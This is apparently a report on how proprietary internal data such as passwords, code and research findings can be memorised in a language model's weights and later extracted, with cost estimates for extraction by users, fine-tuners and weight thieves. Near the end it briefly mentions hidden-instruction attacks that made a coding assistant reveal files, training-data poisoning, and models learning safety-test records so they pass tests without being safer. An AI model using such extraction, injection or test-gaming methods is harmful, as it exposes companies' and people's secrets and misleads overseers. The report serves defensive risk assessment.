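# Memorisation of proprietary internal data in trained model weights, and the risk that it can be extracted

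## How private data can end up in a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model predicts a large body of example text well. Most of that text comes from public web pages, books and open-source code. AI laboratories and other companies also train models on internal data, which is the private code, documents, reviews, logs and experiment results that their own work produces. A growing part of this data consists of research sessions, which are records of how a researcher, an AI agent or both carried out a piece of work.

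Training a model on a company's internal data makes it more useful to the company's staff, but can also leave specific pieces of that data in the weights, where someone with access to the model may later recover them. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model.

Most published measurements of this risk concern public data. Researchers need a model's training data to prove that the model has reproduced it, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that most leading developers do not disclose where theirs came from. Outside researchers therefore work with Wikipedia, well-known books and the few models whose makers publish their training sets. A company could run the same tests on its own secrets, but it has little reason to publish the results. If the tests found memorised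 secrets, outsiders would learn what to look for. If they found none, nobody could check that without seeing the data.

A hypothetical laboratory continues training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on one trillion tokens of internal code and research sessions. The data includes a random six-digit access code and a one-sentence finding about how to train models better.

### How training changes the weights

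Tokens are the words, word fragments, digits and symbols into which software splits a text. Given any run of tokens, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the single steps:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The program generates text by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the calculation. It can either draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, called sampling, or always take the most likely one, called greedy decoding.

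Training runs the same calculation on text that already exists. At each position, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and adjusts the weights to lower it. After a very large number of steps, the weights reflect grammar, common facts and coding conventions, and sometimes a particular string from the training text.

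Suppose that each digit of the laboratory's access code is one token. Before training, nothing favours one digit over another, so each correct digit has a probability of 0.1 and the whole code 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If training raises each correct digit to 0.9, the probability of the full code, following the words that preceded it in the record, becomes 0.9⁶, or 53%. No file inside the model holds the code. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe weights as a store of statistical relationships, which for memorised text are strong enough to regenerate it. (Whether such weights count as a copy in law is a separate question.)

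A short secret also takes up little of a model's capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits of information, so storing it would take the capacity of about six parameters.

### Where internal data enters

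Developers train a model in stages, and internal data can enter at any of them. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Mid-training adds data towards the end of this general training, before the developer tunes the model for use. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the added data as more specialised, often code or mathematics, and mixed with general text. The Allen Institute for AI, which has published the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 models, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pre-training and 100 billion for mid-training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The invented laboratory's trillion tokens would be a very large but realistic mid-training run, since Google trained an internal version of its Gemini model on a dataset of about that size (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, *Customizing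 an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, 2026).

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. A company might use logs of its engineers' conversations with an internal assistant. Ordinary fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, as in earlier stages, so each step makes the exact text of the example answers more probable.

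In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that scored better than the others. Two findings on open models and public data suggest that models still memorise more than a little at this stage, even though nobody gives them a text to imitate.

Reinforcement learning may cause a model to memorise the tasks it is trained on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Only the answers earned rewards, yet the probability of the model generating some of the questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and it could reproduce at least one word for word. Barbero and colleagues could not explain why.

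A model can also memorise what it writes in its own attempts at training tasks. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to answer questions about stories and trivia, and collected false statements from the reasoning that led to correct, rewarded answers. In later multiple-choice tests, the models picked those statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average than before training. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The models retained statements they had retracted a moment later in the same attempt about as well as the rest.

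This suggests that internal data could enter the weights by a route that a search of the training files would miss. An agent might copy the access code from a file into its working notes and then complete its task. The reward would make those notes, including the code, more probable. We don't know how strong this effect would be. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test secrets, and picking a statement from four options, as in their test, is easier than producing it unaided.

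### Memorisation and extraction

A model memorises training data when its weights encode specific details that no one could infer from general patterns. Extraction means recovering those details, usually from the model's outputs. In a widely used test from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a string counts as extractable if the model, prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data, continues with exactly that string under greedy decoding. If the data contained "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester enters the first four words and checks whether the model produces the number. The tester must already have the preceding words, which an outsider may lack.

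A model's weights can contain private data that the model doesn't reveal when asked. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three models for the work email addresses of 200 people at Enron, the energy company whose emails became public during a federal investigation. They left out addresses that followed simply from a person's name. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 15.5% of the addresses within ten tries. Zhang and Mireshghallah then applied reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions that contained no email addresses, and the share peaked at 37.0% during this training. The model never gave any of the 100 invented addresses included to catch lucky guesses. The extra addresses must have been in the weights before the reinforcement learning, but a test at that point would have missed them.

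The chance of extracting a text also rises with the number of attempts. If one attempt produces the text with probability p, then n independent attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, suppose training has raised the probability of producing the access code from a chance rate of one in a million to one in a thousand. That thousandfold increase is strong evidence of memorisation, but a user who tries 100 times still has less than a 10% chance of seeing the code, while a script that tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance.

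In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how much of a book a model has memorised and how much can be extracted. They calculated how probable Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, made each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if it scored higher than every original passage in a book that the same author published after the model's training data ended. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

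It is also a mistake to treat a correct completion as proof that a model memorised the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models, found sequences the models could complete word for word, deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, some because near-copies remained in the data and others because they were simple patterns such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the models completed about 1%. Liu and colleagues therefore call a correct continuation a "completion", and use "extraction" only when they can show that the text was in the training data.

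Longer exact matches are stronger evidence of memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it produced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. The rate was about 1.8% for passages from entries written after its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions did not require memorisation. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones. Cooper and colleagues still consider extraction good evidence of memorisation, once the tester has measured how often the model completes comparable text from outside the training set.

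A model that favours the laboratory's random access code over other codes has almost certainly memorised it, because no general pattern leads to the code. The finding about training is harder to judge, since a capable model might arrive at it from published research alone. If the model states the finding when asked, the laboratory has to ask whether the same model trained without the internal data would have done so too.

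### Exact copies, near copies and meaning

What counts as reproducing a text depends on what makes it valuable. Suppose that the laboratory's code contains this function, which sets the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights:

```
def rate(step):
    return 0.0031 * min(1, step / 4200)
```

A model that had memorised these lines verbatim would return them character for character. A near-verbatim copy might read `def lr(s): return 0.0031 * min(1, s / 4200)`, with new names and the same content. With semantic memorisation, the model might answer a question about training by recommending that the learning rate rise linearly to 0.0031 over the first 4,200 steps and then stay there. That answer would give a competitor everything the function contained, even though no line of code matches. A model may also write different code that does the same job, which is called functional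 memorisation and needs separate tests.

Models often learn facts from a document without memorising its wording. For this reason, *FictionalQA* (2025) treats learning a fact as separate from memorising, word for word, a document that contains it. A search for copied strings detects only word-for-word memorisation.

Barbero and colleagues tried to measure how much such a search misses. They had OLMo 2 13B generate text in the style of its fine-tuning data, which is public, and looked for the closest training example to each output. In one pair, the arithmetic question, the correct answer and most of the working were the same, but the wrong multiple-choice options differed. The pair scored 0.70 on a character-based comparison, well under the usual threshold of 0.9, and 0.99 on a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate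 that character matching undercounts what the model reproduces by a factor of at least ten. However, they set the threshold for a semantic match by eye, and school arithmetic questions resemble one another anyway. The estimate would be more reliable with a comparison against similar questions from outside the training data.

Semantic matching is also unsuitable for some secrets, such as access codes, because a code with one wrong digit looks almost identical to the right one but doesn't work. The laboratory needs an exact comparison for the code. Semantic matching does suit the finding about training, since a paraphrase would reveal as much as a quotation.

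### Leaks that do not come from the weights

Private text can reach outsiders through an AI system without the model memorising it. Employees may paste it into another company's chatbot, as staff at Samsung did with proprietary data. A search tool may fetch an internal document and insert it into the prompt of a user who had no right to read it. Conversation logs may leak from the provider's servers. Agents can also expose data through the queries they issue, the intermediate results they handle, the memory they write and the messages they send to other agents (*Agents That Know Too Much*, 2026). In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks through agents and two other kinds of risk.

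How private data reached a model's output matters because the remedies differ. A company can withdraw a document from a search index, or restrict it to certain staff, within minutes. The weights are the same for every user, and nobody can delete a single record from them the way they would delete a file. An output that matches an internal document does not by itself show that the text came from the weights, because the model may have copied it from its prompt. In a deliberately trivial test, Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, and it repeated text from its training data and text from elsewhere at the same rate. To attribute a match to the weights, an investigator has to get the same output in a fresh session with search, memory and other tools switched off.

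The best-known recent leak from an AI laboratory exposed source code rather than model weights. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Version 2.1.88 had shipped with a source map, a debugging file that links a finished program to its original code, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). According to Axios, in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The code belonged to the tool's "harness", the software that gives the model instructions and access to other programs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the model's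 weights stayed private and that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. A few days earlier the company had left close to 3,000 other files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

Nobody had to query a model to obtain the leaked material, and cleaning training data would not have prevented the leak. But the leak complicates later tests for memorisation. Within hours, other people had copied the code to many public repositories, so any developer's next training set may include it. If a future model reproduces part of Claude Code, testers will not be able to tell from the output alone whether the text came from Anthropic's internal data or the public web.

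## Listing the internal data and who could recover it

Before a company trains a model on its internal data, it needs to list what the data contains and who will be able to use the model. The size of the dataset is a poor measure of the risk. A memorised password may do a great deal of harm if the public can query the model, but does none if only the password's owner can use it.

A useful inventory records what text each data source holds, which staff may already read it, and which parts the model will learn to reproduce. Companies rarely publish such inventories. Google has published the fullest description of a dataset of this kind.

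### What Google put into its internal model

Gemini for Google is a version of Gemini that Google trained for its own engineers. The company keeps billions of lines of code in a single repository, and much of that code depends on libraries and tools that no other company has. These are missing from the training data of a model trained only on public code.

Kini and colleagues divide the training data into six kinds. The table below lists them with their shares of an illustrative sample mixture. Kini and colleagues do not say what sensitive material the data held, so the last column is this report's judgement of what each kind could contain.

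| Kind of data | What it includes | Sample share | Secrets it could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Single files and groups of files, some with a gap for the model to fill | 25% | Proprietary methods, passwords left in files |
| Activity timelines | Tools used, searches made, documents opened | 23% | Unannounced projects, staff members' habits |
| Issues and fixes | Bugs, failed builds and failed tests, with the edits that resolved them | 22% | Security flaws, passwords used while debugging |
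| Code changes and reviews | Code before and after a change, with reviewers' comments | 20% | Reasons for design decisions |
| Knowledge | Technical documents, design documents, questions and answers | 5% | Research findings, product plans |
| Logs and performance | Traces of requests through Google's systems, edits that made code faster | 5% | Customer identifiers, the layout of internal systems |

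In a trillion-token dataset with these shares, 230 billion tokens would come from activity timelines. Timelines, fixes and reviews together would make up 65% of the total, so most of the data would record how engineers worked, and only a quarter would be finished code.

Records of work in progress can hold text that never reached the finished product. Google's code editor logs each edit. A program searches the log for code that failed to build, meaning it could not be turned into a working program, and for the later version that succeeded. The difference between the two versions becomes a training example, paired with the error message. Google obtained millions of examples this way without anyone labelling them. Suppose a developer pastes in a password while getting a build to work, then removes it before submitting the code. Someone who listed only the contents of the repository would miss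 the password, which remains in the training example.

The same passage can also enter the dataset by several routes. One fix might appear in an editing session, in the answer to a reviewer's comment, in a finished file and as a step in a timeline. Kini and colleagues do not describe a search for such overlaps. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so an inventory has to track a secret across all of these routes.

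The risk also depends on how training uses each record. For code edits, Google calculated the loss only on the changed tokens, so those examples did not directly train the model to reproduce the surrounding code. For documents and logs, the model learned to predict every token. Training therefore directly targeted a password in a document, but not one in the unchanged part of an edited file, unless that file also appeared elsewhere in the dataset.

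Google added the data during mid-training. It had first tried to continue from the finished pre-trained model, but the model lost much of its general skill, and its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Google then started from an earlier point in pre-training and mixed some of the original data back in, and the resulting model scored 12.0%. The engineers adjusted all of the model's weights because they judged that methods that train only a small number of added weights could not absorb a dataset of this size. A model with enough capacity to learn a company's libraries can also use that capacity to memorise secrets in the data.

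Google then fine-tuned the model on examples from employee volunteers and anonymised logs of its internal tools. The logs included, for example, the instructions that engineers gave a coding assistant, the code it returned, and whether they accepted it. Human reviewers checked the examples for quality. Kini and colleagues do not explain how Google anonymised the logs. If it removed only engineers' names, any passwords or unreleased results would have remained.

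An inventory needs to list models as well as data. Google tried different data mixtures on smaller models before it trained the two main versions, one for speed and one for harder tasks. It also tested checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. All of these had learned from internal data, and an abandoned test model may have weaker protection than the one in daily use.

A trial in September 2025 shows why Google takes these risks. For seven working days, it randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either the internal model or a control group using ordinary Gemini, without telling them which they had. The internal model needed 23% fewer iterations to satisfy a request, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 17% higher than in the control group. Some developers in the control group looked for ways around the experiment to get the internal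 model back.

The trial compared training on internal data with not doing so, but did not test whether Google could have gained as much by keeping the data out of the weights and letting a search tool fetch relevant files. Kini and colleagues call the results of using a search tool "quite mixed", but their paper gives no numerical comparison. Using a search tool would make it easier to withdraw a document later.

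Their paper is the most detailed public account of a model trained on internal data, but it describes no test for memorisation or extraction and contains no evidence of how much of that data the model can reproduce. It evaluates coding skill, general reasoning and usefulness to developers. Google may have run privacy tests without publishing them. It did set aside part of each fine-tuning dataset for evaluation, which would supply the unseen comparison text that a memorisation test requires.

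The paper also excludes data generated by AI agents, so it barely addresses research sessions in which an agent does the work. Such a session may contain every file the agent opened and the output of every command it ran, including material that no human selected or read.

### What Meta and Anthropic have disclosed

Meta's recording went further than Google's. In April 2026 it began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that the company wanted examples of how people use computers to train AI agents to do the same. Employees could not opt out on their work laptops, and the software could record their activity in Gmail.

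A keystroke log can contain a password as typed, even if the screen showed only dots. Meta employees warned that the company's tool for recording their activity might also capture immigration documents and card details, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, but this helps only when they know in advance that sensitive information will appear.

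The recordings became a security problem before anyone had shown that a model had learned from them. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June 2026 after finding that anyone at the company could read sensitive data from it, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported. The exposed data filled 45,000 database tables and included full prompts, private conversations and performance data, according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. Collecting records from many systems in one place can expose them to people who could not have read the originals, so an inventory should cover the training dataset itself and who can open it.

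Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings, as Business Standard noted in September. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a secondary account, compares earlier reports and finds that they contradict each other on this point. The programme is good evidence of what a company may collect for training, but not of what a model memorises.

Anthropic has disclosed less detail about Claude Opus 5, which matters more to outsiders because it is on public sale. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the model's training data may include data derived from employees' use of internal-only model versions, and that unreleased Anthropic models generated some of the synthetic data (text or images produced by AI for use in training). "Derived" could refer to full conversations, ratings of answers or something else. The summary gives no amounts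 and does not mention internal code or research sessions.

Anthropic's (2026) later descriptions of the training data for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are even shorter, listing public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data but not employee data. The company may still have used employee data, since "private datasets" could include it.

Google distinguishes more clearly between internal and public models. Google Cloud tells customers that it trained its models on publicly available code, Google Cloud material and "other relevant technical information", which could cover a lot. Models trained on Google's internal code cannot be released publicly, according to reporting by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*.

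### Sorting the contents by harm and length

Once a company knows its sources, it can sort the secrets in them by length, by whether a recipient would need the exact text, and by whether the company can make the secret useless after a leak. Length matters because a model is more likely to reproduce a short string without error than a long one.

| Class of secret | Typical length | Is an exact copy needed? | Harm if it gets out | Can the company cancel it? |
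|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access codes | A few characters to a few lines | Yes | Entry to systems or buildings | Yes, by changing them |
| Personal data | A line to a page | For numbers and addresses, but not for facts such as an illness | Fraud, embarrassment, legal claims | Rarely |
| Source code | A line to millions of lines | No, if other code does the same job | Copied products, discovery of security flaws | No, though it can repair the flaws |
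| Unreleased results | A number or a sentence | Only for the numbers | Loss of a lead over competitors | No, but publication ends the need for secrecy |
| Details of safety tests | A sentence to several pages | No | Developers or attackers can prepare for the tests | Partly, by writing new ones |
| Algorithmic insights | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines | No | Competitors can build better models | No |

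Credentials are dangerous, but they are the easiest class of data to handle. Many have a recognisable form, so a scanner can find them before training, and the company can replace any the scanner misses. Personal data needs more care because people can't change their medical histories, and because the company may not know whose data it holds.

Details of safety tests could cause problems even if they never leave the company. A model that learns from records of the tests staff will later use on it may give the expected answers without being any safer. An inventory should flag these records even when every intended user of the model is allowed to read them.

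The inventory's labels have to apply to passages rather than whole research sessions, because one session can contain several classes of data. An agent might read a password from a configuration file, edit proprietary code and end with a sentence about why the experiment worked. If the whole session is labelled "source code", the inventory won't show that it also contains a password and a research finding.

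### Why one sentence can be worth more than a million lines

An algorithmic insight is know-how about building or training AI systems that gives its holder an advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for techniques at every stage, from designing a model to running it cheaply. The report notes that some insights can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

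They see little connection between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A larger secret is somewhat harder to steal, because a thief has to copy more and understand how the parts fit together.

A short insight, such as a better way to train, is valuable because a thief can reuse it to improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them one working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide training. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models more useful.

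The pace of research gives a rough way to express such a gain in time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months through better algorithms. Suppose that the invented laboratory's finding allows the same performance with 20% less computing power. At that pace, it is worth

8 × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 2.6 months

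of the field's average progress. It also saves a fifth of the computing cost of each later training run to which it still applies. The estimate depends on the old rate continuing, and a faster field would shorten the lead.

A million lines of internal code may be less useful outside the company that wrote it. Much of Google's code, for instance, would not run without Google's own storage and computing systems. A competitor would have to rewrite it, and might find it quicker to start from scratch. Some code is an exception, such as a complete program for training a leading model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would count as an algorithmic insight.

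Longer text is also harder to extract exactly. If a finding is 30 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the model produces the exact sentence with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and paraphrases add to the chance of a leak. A million lines of code at ten tokens each is ten million tokens, so even with a probability of 0.9999 per token, the chance of reproducing all of it without an error is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A determined person would extract the code in pieces and correct the errors, but would need a suitable prompt for each piece.

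An insight loses value if the recipient can't act on it. Using a new training method, for example, takes computers, data and skilled engineers, although someone without them could sell the idea to a company that has them. An insight also loses value once others discover it independently or can infer it from how the finished product behaves. For each insight, an inventory can record how many people know it, whether outsiders could work it out, and how long the developer's lead is likely to last.

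Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based these expert judgements on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists and on published cases. They did not estimate how much damage the theft of any particular insight would do. Each company has to make that estimate itself, and the researchers who understand a finding are probably better placed to do so than the security staff.

### The invented laboratory's two secrets

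The hypothetical laboratory's trillion tokens contain far more than two secrets. Its access code and its finding differ in almost every way that matters for an inventory.

The access code belongs with the other credentials. To use it, a recipient needs all six digits and some idea of what they open. The laboratory can change the code in minutes, but a leak may let a stranger in until it does.

The finding is an ordinary English sentence, so no scanner can recognise it by its form. It may appear in the notes of the session that produced it, in the code that applies it and in a review comment that explains the change, so deleting one copy would leave the others. The laboratory also cannot make the finding useless to a competitor that has learned it.

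### Who could recover the data

An ordinary user can send prompts and read the answers. The provider limits the number of prompts and can filter the answers. Most users don't know the words that came before a secret in the training data, so they can't run the most effective test for extracting it. The finding is more exposed to these users than the access code is, because they can ask how to train models better.

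A user also has to recognise a secret among wrong answers. Suppose the right prompt makes the model produce the true access code once in a thousand attempts, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other codes. In 10,000 attempts the true code would appear about ten times, and it would be unusual for any other code to appear three times, so the user could identify the true code by its repetition. In practice the model would also favour familiar sequences such as 123456, which the user would have to discount. The finding is harder to recognise, since a model can produce many plausible claims about training, and checking one may take an expensive experiment.

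A customer allowed to fine-tune the model can change its behaviour as well as query it. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment on Enron's emails, further training on harmless questions made a model reveal more private addresses. The training files contained no private data, so a provider checking them for it would have found none. However, the experiment used a model with public weights, and a commercial service might not permit the same kind of training. If a service also reports the training loss on uploaded text, a customer can use it to learn how probable the model finds a guessed secret.

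An employee without clearance often knows more than an outsider about where a secret might be. Knowing project names, standard file headers and the usual layout of a configuration file helps them reconstruct the text that came before the secret. An internal model may also have fewer filters than a public one. Google's trial involved 29,000 developers, and Kini and colleagues do not discuss whether all of them had permission to read everything in the training data.

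Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list leakage through coding assistants among 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. An assistant that has learned from a company's entire codebase, or can search it, in effect has broader permissions than any single user and may reveal code from a project the user cannot open. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern. They give two examples, neither of which demonstrates leakage of memorised code. In one, researchers showed that attackers could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's assistant reveal files it could already read. The other involved planting files in training data so that an assistant would suggest insecure code. The risk of leakage from the weights follows from how models learn, but the report includes no measured case of it inside a company.

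The same report recommends dividing insights between separate teams, so that someone who breaks into one team's files learns little about another's. Training one model on both teams' data can undo that separation. If each team had its own model, each model would be trained on less data, and the company would lose some of the benefit that Google measured.

A thief who has the weights faces none of the provider's limits. They can make unlimited attempts to extract data, retrain the model and calculate the probability of any text, all without leaving a trace in the laboratory's logs. If a secret is short, they can calculate the probability of every possible value instead of waiting for the model to produce the right one.

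To recover the access code, the thief enters the words that preceded it and calculates the next-digit probabilities after every possible sequence of earlier digits. This takes one calculation for the first digit, ten for the second and so on up to 100,000 for the sixth, or 111,111 in all. Each calculation requires about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ for the laboratory's model, so the search takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can perform around 10¹⁵ a second at its peak, and a few of them would finish within minutes. A code with a probability of one in a thousand would be about a thousand times more likely than the average code.

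A thief who has stolen the weights can't list every possible sentence, so finding memorised data still takes questions, sampling and judgement. The weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to make the model. The thief already has a working copy of that model. The recovered data would help in building the next one, so it is worth most to a thief with the computers to train it.

The laboratory therefore has to rank combinations of secret and recipient by the harm they could cause. The access code is most dangerous if it reaches an employee who has physical access to the lock. The finding would do more damage if it reached a fine-tuning customer that also trains its own models, and the laboratory could not fix that leak by changing a code.

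## Estimating which records the model will memorise

An inventory of a company's data doesn't show which records a model will memorise. The company can test for this only once the model exists, so it needs an estimate before it pays for training. The chance that a model memorises a record depends mainly on how often the record occurs in the training data, how easily the model can predict its text, when in training it appears, and how large the model is. What someone can later extract also depends on how much of the surrounding text they can supply.

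### Repetition, model size and context

Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models with up to 6 billion parameters reproduced more of their training data when the models were larger, when the data held more copies of a text, and when the prompt was longer. Memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of model size, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), so each tenfold increase in parameters adds a similar amount. It rises more steeply with repetition, more than doubling when the number of copies doubles.

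Most of the passages that models of every size could reproduce were code snippets or widely copied texts such as open-source licences. But the largest model failed to reproduce some sequences that occurred thousands of times in the training data, often because it got a few unimportant characters wrong.

Observations like these can't separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability, because a licence is both common and easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore randomised how many times they inserted each text into the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, inserting each book passage, biography or test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

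The larger models memorised texts after fewer copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the dataset. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for someone who knew the rest of it to infer a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy. In the invented laboratory's dataset of a trillion tokens, the same frequency would be 160 copies. The laboratory should treat 160 as too high, because its model is more than 12 times larger and would probably need fewer.

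Accuracy fell considerably when the attacker knew only the person's name. Extra context lets an attacker extract more of what the weights already hold. Some details were also easier to recover than others from the same biography, so a model may memorise one line of a research session and not the next.

The number of copies that seems to matter depends on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the 8-billion-parameter model assigned to it, but exact reproduction began to increase only at 16 copies. Someone who stole the weights could therefore detect memorisation that an ordinary user would never see.

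Among much larger models, the bigger ones also seem to memorise more. Before the extra training in Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters produced 0.5% of the Enron addresses, one with 397 billion produced 5.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, produced 15.5%. The three models had different designs and training data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

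### Unusual text and secrets in plain view

Unusual text is usually less likely to be memorised than ordinary text with the same number of copies. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on six kinds of public text. On average, the passages that the models memorised were easier to compress than the rest, and the models had assigned them higher probability before fine-tuning. A random access code is harder to memorise than a licence notice with the same number of copies, but it needs attention because of the harm it could do if extracted.

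The text around a secret in a training record can affect memorisation more than the number of copies does. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite emails. Some emails were canaries, training records containing an invented secret, in this case a random four-digit code. For these, the model always had to write the code at the end of its answer. The models barely memorised the code when it also appeared in the prompt, even after many repetitions, but a few repetitions could be enough when the code was blacked out in the prompt.

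A model that can see the code in its prompt can copy it, so the training penalty is small and training changes the weights little. If the code is missing from the prompt, the model can lower the penalty only by storing the code in its weights.

How well the model memorised a secret also depended on the other secrets in the dataset. In one run, Schwarzschild and colleagues mixed canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times. Those that appeared twice left a clear trace, and the model could reproduce many that appeared four times. When every canary in the run appeared only twice, the trace disappeared. But Wei and colleagues found that inserting test questions had little effect on how well a model memorised biographies or book passages. Their texts were of different kinds, while the canaries shared one format, which may be why the canaries reinforced each other. A company with thousands of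 similar configuration files has data more like the canaries, so it should not assess each password as if it were the only one.

### Position in training

Wei and colleagues also varied when the inserted texts appeared during the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. If the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. If they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they appeared throughout. In the fine-tuning experiments, a canary that appeared a few times near the end could be memorised more strongly than one that appeared far more often but earlier.

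Internal data added in mid-training is therefore at greater risk of being memorised, because it comes late. The laboratory could put its most sensitive files at the start of the run and follow them with ordinary text. However, in Wei and colleagues' experiment, 75 billion tokens followed the first quarter, and their model was a hundredth of the size of the laboratory's. The laboratory's model might need much more text to forget the same material.

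Later training can also suppress memorised information without removing it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access that affects all old facts together from a slower erosion of each fact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on an artificial grammar and then on a version with some rules deleted. The longer this second training lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn the deleted rules. A short final stage of training might therefore hide a password that a little further training would bring back.

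### Secrets that appear only once

A password that an agent prints only once, in a single session, may still be a memorisation risk. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied similarly rare text in two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. The makers of both models had published the training data, its order and many checkpoints, so the researchers could test later checkpoints for a passage the model had already trained on.

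They selected passages that a compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth, and removed any that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text from the period under study. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the token edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true text.

The models never memorised most of the passages. But the average number of edits did not rise during training, as it would have if the models were steadily forgetting. The number for individual passages went up and down. Some needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 of Pythia's training and fewer than 10 at a later checkpoint, although the model had not seen them again.

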